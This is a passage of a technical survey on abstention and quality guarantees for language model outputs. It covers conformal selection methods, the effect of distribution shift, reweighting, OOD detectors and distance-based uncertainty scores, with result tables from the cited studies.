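A small p means few bad outputs looked as good as this one. For a batch of m new outputs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position j at which the p-value is at most αj/m. It then shows the outputs with the j smallest p-values. Suppose four reports have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.40, and the limit α is 10%. The cut-offs are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10, so the system shows the first three.

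Averaged across 500 repetitions, the error among shown X-ray reports stayed within the limit, and about 500 labelled reports were enough for the method to be useful. The method showed a smaller share of the acceptable reports than of the acceptable answers in question answering. In question answering with a 5% limit, it showed about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. Treating a model's stated probability of being right as accurate pushed the error above the limit.

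The guarantee is an expectation over batches, and a batch in which the system shows nothing counts as having no errors. An average error rate of 10% could therefore come from nine empty batches and one in which every output is bad. The X-ray labels are also lenient, since a report can be wrong about two findings and still count as acceptable.

Marking outputs as acceptable or bad discards information when quality is graded, as with summaries. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) introduces SCoRE, a method that works with any loss between 0 and 1. SCoRE gives each output an e-value E, a non-negative number computed so that the expected value of E × loss is at most 1. The system shows an output only if E is at least 1/α. The loss of any shown output is then at most α × E × loss, so the expected loss from shown outputs, averaged over all inputs, is at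 most α.

In practice, this version amounts to showing an output when

(1 + total loss of the calibration outputs that look at least as safe) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration summaries and a limit of 0.1, the total loss can be at most 9. The BBC summaries in Ren and colleagues' ratings have an average loss of about 0.3, so a score no better than chance would let the system show about 30% of them. Another version of SCoRE limits the average loss per shown output. Meeting a limit below 0.3 on these summaries would require a score that picks out the better ones.

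| Method | Error it limits | Strength of guarantee | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and Shinnou | among shown outputs | high probability | question answering |
| Lin and Dong | among shown outputs | asymptotic | question answering |
| Lee and colleagues | among shown outputs | high probability | question answering |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | over all inputs | expectation or high probability | question answering |
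| Gui and colleagues | among shown outputs, averaged over batches | expectation | question answering, X-ray reports |
| Bai and Jin | either | expectation | drug discovery, health prediction, language models |

Some studies tested only question answering, not summarization or translation. The mathematics of the guarantee doesn't depend on the task, but coverage does, so a developer can't infer from results on trivia questions how many summaries a system would show.

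### What happens when the mix of inputs changes?

The guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the new ones are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If all the calibration articles come from the BBC and the new one comes from CNN, the articles are not exchangeable, because an article's position in the sequence indicates its source.

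A change in the proportion of easy and hard inputs can break the guarantee, even if the system performs exactly as before on each kind. Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, the system shows 80% of its outputs for easy inputs, of which 2.5% are bad, and 40% of its outputs for hard inputs, of which 20% are bad. The error rate among shown outputs then rises as the share of hard inputs grows.

| Inputs | Outputs shown | Bad outputs shown | Error among shown outputs |
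|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy, 200 hard | 720 | 32 | 4.4% |
| 200 easy, 800 hard | 480 | 68 | 14.2% |

With enough labels, a developer who calibrated on the first mix could have certified a 5% error limit. On the second mix, the error is nearly three times that limit, even though the system abstains more.

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculates how bad this can get for the procedure that Gui and colleagues use. Let bad cases make up a share b of the calibration set and a share r of the new inputs, and suppose that the scores of bad cases follow the same distribution in both. With large samples, the worst possible average error is

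r × min(1, α/b).

With a 10% limit, b = 20% and r = 80%, this is 40%. The limit still holds if bad cases are at least as common in the calibration set as among the new inputs, so a developer who is unsure what users will send is safer calibrating on a mix with a larger share of bad cases.

Choi also considers comparing each new output only with the bad calibration cases, so that the result doesn't depend on what share of the calibration cases are bad. But with only 19 bad cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. At a 10% limit, the system would have to show at least half of every batch or nothing. Choi's experiments use molecules rather than text, but the formula applies to any score.

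Another approach is to set a separate threshold for each group of inputs. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions grouped by domain and difficulty. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials with a single threshold. With group thresholds, errors stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one benchmark for the two stronger models, but the share of questions these models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder benchmark, one of them abstained on every question.

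Setting a separate threshold for each group helps if the proportions of known groups change but the inputs within each group stay similar to earlier ones. A summarizer trained on BBC articles could have separate thresholds for sport and politics, but they would not cover a chat dialogue, which belongs to neither group.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If the developer knows how the inputs have changed, the old labels can still be useful. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs are common while the chance of a good output for any given input stays the same. The correction gives each calibration input x a weight equal to a density ratio,

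w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is its probability density in the calibration data and q(x) is its density among the new inputs. The estimated error among shown outputs is then

(total weight of the bad shown outputs) / (total weight of all shown outputs).

In the example, easy inputs fell from 80% to 20% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.25, and hard inputs rose from 20% to 80%, so each gets a weight of 4. The calibration set has 16 bad shown outputs from easy inputs and 16 from hard inputs, with a total weight of 16 × 0.25 + 16 × 4 = 68. All 720 shown outputs have a total weight of 480. The estimated error rate is 68/480, or 14.2%, which is correct for the new mix. Computing it required no new quality labels.

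The density ratio is unknown for real text, but a developer can estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from a sample of new ones. If the two sets are the same size, the classifier's odds that x is new estimate w(x). This works like the binary logits score, except that the second set contains users' inputs rather than general web text.

The correction uses up data quickly. A common measure of how many equally weighted examples a weighted set is worth is the effective sample size,

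(Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the example, the 1,000 weighted calibration inputs are equivalent to about 308 unweighted ones. If one kind of input makes up 1% of the calibration set but 99% of the new inputs, ten calibration examples have a weight of 99 each, the other 990 have almost none, and the whole set is equivalent to about ten. Even with no errors, ten examples are too few to certify a 10% error limit with the Clopper-Pearson bound. If the calibration set contains no inputs of that kind, the ratio is undefined for them, and weighting cannot help.

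Even news from another publisher may be too different for weighting to work. Binary logits separated BBC articles from CNN/Daily Mail ones almost perfectly, so the embeddings of the two collections barely overlap. A classifier trained on those embeddings would probably give most BBC articles a weight near zero. If part of the difference is only layout, leaving layout out of the classifier would keep many calibration examples usable. But the developer would have to assume that layout doesn't affect quality, and couldn't check this without labels from the new publisher.

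Bai and Jin extend SCoRE to covariate shift with weights of this kind. The two sets of inputs no longer need to have the same distribution, but they must still overlap enough, and the weights must be accurate.

### When can a system certify both error and coverage?

A system that shows almost no outputs can meet an error limit and still be useless. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) therefore ask when a developer can guarantee, on shifted inputs, both an error rate of at most α among shown outputs and coverage of at least β. Their procedure either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or refuses to certify any.

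The two requirements need different data. Checking coverage takes only the scores of new inputs, so unlabelled ones are enough. Checking the error rate takes quality labels, which come from the old data after reweighting. For n labelled old examples and m unlabelled new ones, Liu and colleagues' results follow the rough pattern

s ≈ (1/κ) √(β/n) + √(β/m) + ρ/κ.

Here, s is the gap between the required coverage and the maximum coverage achievable within the error limit. κ depends on how the error rate behaves near that maximum, and ρ reflects mistakes in the weights. If the gap is smaller than the right-hand side, the data are insufficient. A gap half as large requires about four times as much data of both kinds, and the simulations closely matched this relationship.

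No amount of data will produce a valid certificate if the required coverage is higher than the model and score can achieve within the error limit. Liu and colleagues also prove that if a developer knows only that the weights stay below some maximum, no procedure can achieve these rates in general, however large the samples. Their practical version therefore assumes that the inputs fall into groups chosen in advance and that the shift can be described exactly in terms of those groups.

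In tests on 1,024 combinations of settings, the procedure certified 583 with the true weights but only 8 with estimated weights. Neither version produced an invalid certificate. Simpler methods without the joint guarantee did have statistically significant violations. A method that used estimates without any safety margin had them in 662 settings, one that ignored the coverage requirement in 108, and weighted conformal prediction in 40. The procedure was therefore almost unusable without the true weights, which no developer would have.

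Liu and colleagues also tried a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) to questions about news articles (NewsQA). The procedure did not certify any threshold. This was probably the correct outcome, because a later analysis estimated that the required coverage was unattainable for every combination of requirements tested. The study has no comparable result for summaries or translations.

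### Could an OOD detector keep inputs within the guarantee?

Another option is to keep the guarantee unchanged and restrict the inputs it covers. An OOD detector would reject unfamiliar inputs, and a calibrated threshold would then decide which outputs to show for the rest. The developer would have to fix the detector's cut-off in advance and filter the calibration set the same way.

The guarantee would then require the new inputs that pass the filter to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs that pass it, which is a much stronger condition than a high AUROC. Suppose a service is calibrated on BBC articles, and each detector's cut-off accepts 95% of BBC articles. The service then receives 5,000 BBC articles and 5,000 from CNN and the Daily Mail. The table uses the error rates that Hofmann and colleagues measured without auxiliary data.

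| Detector | BBC articles accepted | CNN/Daily Mail articles accepted | CNN/Daily Mail share of accepted articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 4,750 | 4,608 | 49% |
| AP-OOD | 4,750 | 644 | 12% |

If the 12% share carries over to the shown summaries, a 5% limit on bad summaries for BBC articles guarantees only that about 16% or fewer are bad overall, because all the unfamiliar summaries might be bad. The real rate would probably be much lower, since raters scored CNN/Daily Mail summaries only a little below BBC ones. But this estimate relies on knowing the summaries' quality under this particular shift, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The 12% also comes from testing on labelled CNN and Daily Mail articles, and a developer has no such figure for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

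The approach is more promising for far shifts. Even plain MD rejected nearly all the chat dialogues, so they would barely affect the guarantee for BBC articles. Far-shifted inputs are also the ones for which reweighting fails. But a filter does nothing about changes within the familiar data. If a service starts to receive more long political features and fewer short crime reports, every article may still look like BBC news while the average difficulty rises.

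A developer can look for such changes without quality labels by training a classifier to distinguish recently accepted inputs from accepted calibration inputs. If it does clearly better than chance on held-out examples, the two sets are not exchangeable. The change may still be harmless, as it was for the legal translations, so the developer would need to collect new labels to find out whether the error rate has risen.

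New labels are the most dependable remedy. Choi shows that a random labelled sample from the new population restores the guarantee without any assumption about the old data. Adding old examples can let the system abstain less often if bad outputs have the same score distribution in both populations. Without that assumption, Choi's corrected method for combining old and new examples never shows an output that a system calibrated on the new sample alone would withhold. A service with one fixed threshold can check its error rate by having people rate a random sample of recently shown summaries. If 10 of 200 are bad, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate among summaries shown in that period is 8.3%, however much the inputs differ from the original calibration set.

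## Do these methods work for large general-purpose language models?

It's obvious what counts as familiar text for a summarizer trained only on BBC articles, but not for a general-purpose language model. Developers pretrain a general-purpose model on a huge and usually secret collection of text, then train it further on instructions and on people's preferences among its answers. A kind of text can be common in one phase and absent from the next, so even someone with all the training data would have to decide which phase counts. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* adds that a large model may do badly on some of the tasks its pretraining data covers, so an input that resembles that data wouldn't guarantee a good output.

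Applying OOD detection to such a model therefore requires a substitute for the training distribution. If the developer has fine-tuned the model for one task, the fine-tuning set can serve. A company that uses the model without fine-tuning can instead use the kinds of request it designed its service to handle. A third option is to use the model's knowledge, counting a question as unfamiliar if the model never learned the information needed to answer it.

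These substitutes can disagree. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general model to summarize its own discharge letters, then opens the service to other hospitals.

| Input | Like the fine-tuning set? | Like the expected traffic? | Within the model's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter about a broken wrist | yes | yes | yes |
| Letter in another hospital's layout | no | yes | yes |
| Letter about a drug approved last week | yes | yes | no |
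| Film review | no | no | yes |

A detector fitted to the fine-tuning set might flag the letter with the new layout, even though the model could probably summarize it well. The detector would probably accept the letter about the new drug, because that letter looks like any other.

### Using the base model as a background

When a fine-tuning set exists, the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the background. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-Distribution Detector*. The OOD score of an input x is

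log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x).

This is the likelihood ratio that Ren, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2019, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means less familiar text. They had to train a separate background model, but here the base model already exists. The method also suits decoder-only models, which include most large language models, because they process input and output as one sequence and assign a probability to every input token. A summarizer with a separate encoder gives only the probability of the output.

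With the hospital's model, a standard confidentiality notice would score about 0, because both models assign it a high probability. A discharge letter should score below 0, since fine-tuning makes such letters more probable. A film review should score higher than either.

The method needs token probabilities from both models and a second pass over each input. Many developers fine-tune with a loss that covers only the output tokens, so the model's probabilities for inputs change only as a side effect, and the ratio may detect little. A company that uses a general chat model without further fine-tuning also has no narrow fine-tuning set, since instruction training covers many kinds of tasks.

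### Can distance rank a large model's outputs?

Ren and colleagues tested only encoder-decoder models, but they expected their method to work on decoder-only models too. In principle the change is small, because a developer can average the vectors of the prompt tokens to get an input embedding and those of the generated tokens to get an output embedding. In an early test on a 160-million-parameter decoder-only model, however, Hofmann and colleagues found that MD did worse than perplexity at detecting unfamiliar text.

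Most work on larger models instead tests whether distance can distinguish good outputs from bad ones. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues compared MD, RMD and robust density estimation (RDE) with some two dozen other scores. They used two base models without instruction training, Stable LM 2 with 12 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, and tested them on four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and XSum, the BBC collection.

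The table gives the average prediction rejection ratio, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole output, not adjusted for length. SAR samples several outputs and measures how well they agree, giving more weight to words that matter more to the meaning.

| Score | Questions, Stable LM | Questions, Mistral | Summaries and translations, Stable LM | Summaries and translations, Mistral |
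|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| SAR | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MD | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| RMD | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| RDE | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

All three distance scores were close to random except on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where they reached between 0.29 and 0.39. Even there, sequence probability did better with Mistral and about as well or better with Stable LM.

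These results are consistent with the 2022 paper. Vashurin and colleagues fitted each Gaussian to training examples from the same dataset they tested on, so none of the test inputs was unfamiliar. In the 2022 paper, input RMD was also nearly useless within a single dataset. It was useful mainly for separating news from chat logs, and the LM-Polygraph tests contain no such mixture.

Another reason the summarization result is weak evidence is that nearly all the summaries were bad, so how well a score ranks them doesn't reveal much about the score. The models received a prompt with no example summaries, and their summaries averaged 0.03 and 0.07 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Sequence probability had a negative ratio on Stable LM's summaries, so withholding the least probable ones was worse than withholding at random.

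The Gaussians may also have been poorly estimated. Mistral's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and the researchers set aside only 1,000 training examples per dataset. That is too few for the covariance matrix to have an inverse, so the distance has to be approximated. RDE avoids this problem by reducing the number of dimensions, and it did better on questions, but it was worse than random on summaries and translations.

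### Scoring each token at several layers

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, who wrote the token-level paper, kept the Mahalanobis distance but changed almost everything around it. They compute a distance for every token and then average the distances, instead of averaging the tokens first. For L token vectors hᵢ with average z, and the same mean and covariance S throughout,

(1/L) Σᵢ MD(hᵢ) = MD(z) + (1/L) Σᵢ (hᵢ − z)ᵀ S⁻¹ (hᵢ − z).

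The last term measures how widely the tokens spread around their own average. The older method ignores this spread. For example, if a coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, a text with two tokens at 3 and −3 has an average of 0 and so an MD of 0, but each token has an MD of 9. Fitting the Gaussian to tokens also provides far more data for estimating the covariance, since 1,000 responses of 30 tokens give 30,000 vectors, though neighbouring tokens are not independent.

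The full method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and grade each response. Keep the tokens of the good ones, which means exactly correct answers for some tasks and an AlignScore above 0.3 for the others.
2. At every layer of the model, fit a Gaussian to the activations of those tokens.
3. For each response in a second set of graded examples, compute every token's distance at each layer, then average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
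4. Compress these numbers to ten, because the layers' scores are highly correlated, and train a linear regression on them to predict the quality of the response.
5. Fit the Gaussians again using all the graded examples.

A relative version also subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, and the regression can take sequence probability as an extra input.

When the first step uses only good responses, the distance measures how far a text is from this model's successful answers to this kind of prompt, rather than how far it is from the training data. On two of the question-answering datasets, that choice raised the prediction rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3. Layers in the middle of the model usually worked better than the final layer, which Ren and colleagues had used.

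Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), using eleven datasets. With averaged embeddings, MD, RMD and RDE again performed close to random or worse on nearly every dataset except GSM8k. The table shows the Llama results for the three summarization datasets, with quality measured by AlignScore.

| Score | XSum | SAMSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
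|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.128 | 0.218 | 0.096 |
| Perplexity | −0.108 | 0.308 | 0.242 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.012 | 0.206 | 0.096 |
| Regression on relative token distances | 0.181 | 0.282 | −0.004 |
| The same, with sequence probability | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.016 |

The regression helps on BBC articles, where token probabilities do worse than random, and adding sequence probability makes it the best score on chat dialogues. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, both versions of the regression are close to random, while perplexity works moderately well. The gains are more consistent on questions with long answers. Across all the datasets, the regression with sequence probability has the best average rank of the 14 scores compared for Llama.

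It also added only 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, whereas scores that sample five outputs added 315% to 700%. On most datasets, 200 to 500 graded examples gave results only slightly worse than several thousand did.

### What happens when the task changes?

The regression learns from graded examples, so it can itself fail on unfamiliar data. To test this, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues trained it on 400 examples from every dataset except the one they tested on. They did the same with a hybrid that combines the regression's output with sequence probability by rank, similar to Ren and colleagues' rank sum.

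| Score | Trained on | SAMSum | MedQUAD | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | nothing | 0.218 | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |
| Regression with sequence probability | same dataset | 0.408 | 0.575 | 0.353 | 0.542 | 0.816 |
| Regression with sequence probability | other datasets | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.122 | 0.598 | 0.681 |
| Rank hybrid | same dataset | 0.297 | 0.506 | 0.308 | 0.653 | 0.609 |
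| Rank hybrid | other datasets | 0.229 | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.644 | 0.770 |

On MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and on TruthfulQA, the regression did worse than sequence probability, which needs no training. The hybrid did better than the regression, but on SAMSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA it was almost exactly as good as sequence probability alone. Its real gains were on SciQ and MMLU, both sets of exam-style questions. SAPLMA, an earlier method that trains a small neural network on the model's activations, scored close to zero on most of the datasets.

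A developer who uses the regression should therefore collect graded examples of the task at hand. The paper advises caution in applying the regression to data from outside the source of its training examples. The score is least reliable on unfamiliar input, which is an awkward limitation for a method derived from OOD detection.

### Familiar and wrong

Agnimo and colleagues argue that distance scores are better read as signals of familiarity than of confidence in a response. A hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so the two can look equally typical.

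Their tests cover four kinds of failure. In RAGTruth, people have marked unsupported statements in summaries and other responses based on a supplied text. PreciseWikiQA has questions about short facts, without any supporting text, LongWiki has questions that need long factual answers, and NonExistentRefusal has questions about things that don't exist. The table gives AUROCs for detecting bad responses, averaged over two Llama 2 chat models and an instruction-trained version of Mistral.

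| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens in the response | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| MD | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| RMD | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| RDE | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. On RAGTruth they did far worse than chance, so responses with unsupported statements tended to lie closer to the centre of the training data than sound responses did. If its sign were reversed, MD would have an AUROC of 0.73, higher than that of any other uncertainty score on that task.

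Response length probably explains much of this. For the larger Llama model on RAGTruth, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Longer texts also tend to have embeddings closer to the mean, so distance would be low for the responses most likely to contain an error. Agnimo and colleagues didn't test whether MD stays below chance among responses of similar length.

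The result for things that don't exist has a simpler explanation. The researchers fitted each Gaussian to the training portion of the same task, which also consists of questions about made-up names, so a response to a false premise is typical of that data rather than unfamiliar. Fitting the Gaussian to questions about real things might have given a very different result.

Their version of RMD also differs from the 2022 paper's in taking the square root of each distance before subtracting. This can change how two texts rank in familiarity. Suppose one text has squared distances of 100 to the task data and 90 to the background, and another has 4 and 0. Subtracting the squared distances gives 10 and 4, so the first text looks less familiar. Subtracting the square roots gives about 0.5 and 2, which reverses the order. How much this affected the results is unclear, but plain MD did no better.

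Claim-conditioned probability was one of the most consistent scores. At each step, it looks at the tokens the model might have chosen and asks a separate entailment model which of them would keep the meaning and which would contradict it. The score for that step is

(probability of tokens that keep the meaning) / (probability of tokens that keep or contradict it).

If a model writes "began" with a probability of 0.5, and the alternatives are "started" at 0.4 and "ended" at 0.1, the score is 0.9 because "began" and "started" mean the same thing. The method thus corrects for synonyms dividing the probability between them.

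Distance can still improve a probability-based score. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tried to find false claims in long texts written by Mistral. Claim-conditioned probability alone had an AUROC of 0.716 and their distance-based regression alone had 0.647, but combining the two by rank raised the AUROC to 0.750.

### Borrowing OOD scores from classifiers

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, note that choosing the next token is a classification problem. The last layer of a language model holds a weight vector w for every token in the vocabulary. It computes each token's logit as the dot product of w and the current activation vector z, plus a bias if the model has one. Two existing OOD detectors for image classifiers use only this last layer, so the researchers applied them at each generation step and averaged the results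 over the response.

One detector measures how closely z points in the direction of the winning token's weight vector, after subtracting the mean training activation μ. The other measures how far z would have to move before a different token won. If token a has the highest logit, the distance to the boundary with token c is approximately

(logit of a − logit of c) / ‖w_a − w_c‖.

The score averages this distance over the k strongest alternatives and divides by ‖z − μ‖. A short distance means that a small change in z would change the top token. If the top token's logit leads by 2, the distance is 0.5 when the two weight vectors are 4 apart and 2 when they are 1 apart. Words with similar meanings may have similar weight vectors, in which case a narrow lead over a synonym would count as less uncertain than the same lead over an unrelated word.

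Both detectors need the mean activation, μ, which can't be calculated directly when the training data is secret. The researchers replace it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, because a well-trained classifier's mean activation should lie near the point where its predictions are most uncertain. They can calculate this point from the weights alone. In a model whose last layer has no bias terms, such as Llama 3.2, the point is zero.

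On CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, the direction-based detector had an AUROC of 0.661 with this substitute. When the researchers instead estimated μ from CSQA's own training questions, the AUROC fell to 0.628, slightly below perplexity's 0.632. So for this score, a reference calculated from the model worked better than one estimated from a narrow sample.

The next table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on CSQA and on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AQuA. The Llama model has 3 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 7 billion.

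| Score | CSQA, Llama | GSM8K, Llama | AQuA, Llama | CSQA, Qwen | GSM8K, Qwen | AQuA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy, three samples | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Direction of the activation | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

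The distance to the boundary beats perplexity in every column, by 3 to 11 percentage points. The AQuA figures come from only 254 questions, so small differences there mean little. Neither detector noticeably slows generation. Sampling does poorly here partly because a mathematics problem can be solved correctly in different ways, so disagreement between samples doesn't always indicate a mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as with trivia questions.

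These scores come from OOD detection, but the paper tests them on predicting wrong answers, with no shift in the inputs, so they are no longer OOD detectors in the strict sense. Both depend on how clearly one token stands out from the others in the model's output, which makes them closer to perplexity than to RMD. They might therefore share perplexity's weakness with copied text and stock phrases, but the paper doesn't test this.

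### Larger models and closed services

Most of the models in these four studies have between 3 and 13 billion parameters and are several generations old as of late 2026. Liu and colleagues extended their tests to a 32-billion-parameter model. Distance scores, layer regressions and the two geometric detectors need access to activations, which the companies behind the strongest models don't usually provide.

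A developer who sees only a model's text can still sample several answers and compare them. Vashurin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from 2024, on three question-answering datasets. The best measures of agreement had an average prediction rejection ratio of 0.42, and asking the model to do some reasoning and then state its confidence gave 0.40. Stated confidence was clearly better on multiple-choice questions, where the answers are too short for samples to differ in informative ways.

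Sequence probability is less suited to summaries because it works less well on long outputs. Across all the datasets Vashurin and colleagues used with the two open models, its ratio fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those over 210. One measure of agreement in meaning had almost the same ratio for both lengths (0.64 and 0.63). For a service that writes summaries with a closed model, agreement between samples is probably the best of these options, if the service can generate each summary several times.

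None of the four studies tests a frontier model on summarizing or translating unfamiliar input, so they don't show how much such input still degrades the best models' output. The old test bed would be poorly suited to measuring this, because CNN articles, film subtitles and Reddit posts are all common on the web and a large model has probably seen many of each. Languages with little online text, or specialist documents written after the model's training ended, would make a harder test.

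The evidence is better on whether models decline when they should. The three older models in Agnimo and colleagues' tests accepted the false premise in 83% to 96% of questions about things that don't exist. Newer models seem to do better, but in Lei and colleagues' test GPT-5.6 Sol still answered many questions it should have refused, so a service built on a model like that can't leave the decision to abstain entirely to the model.
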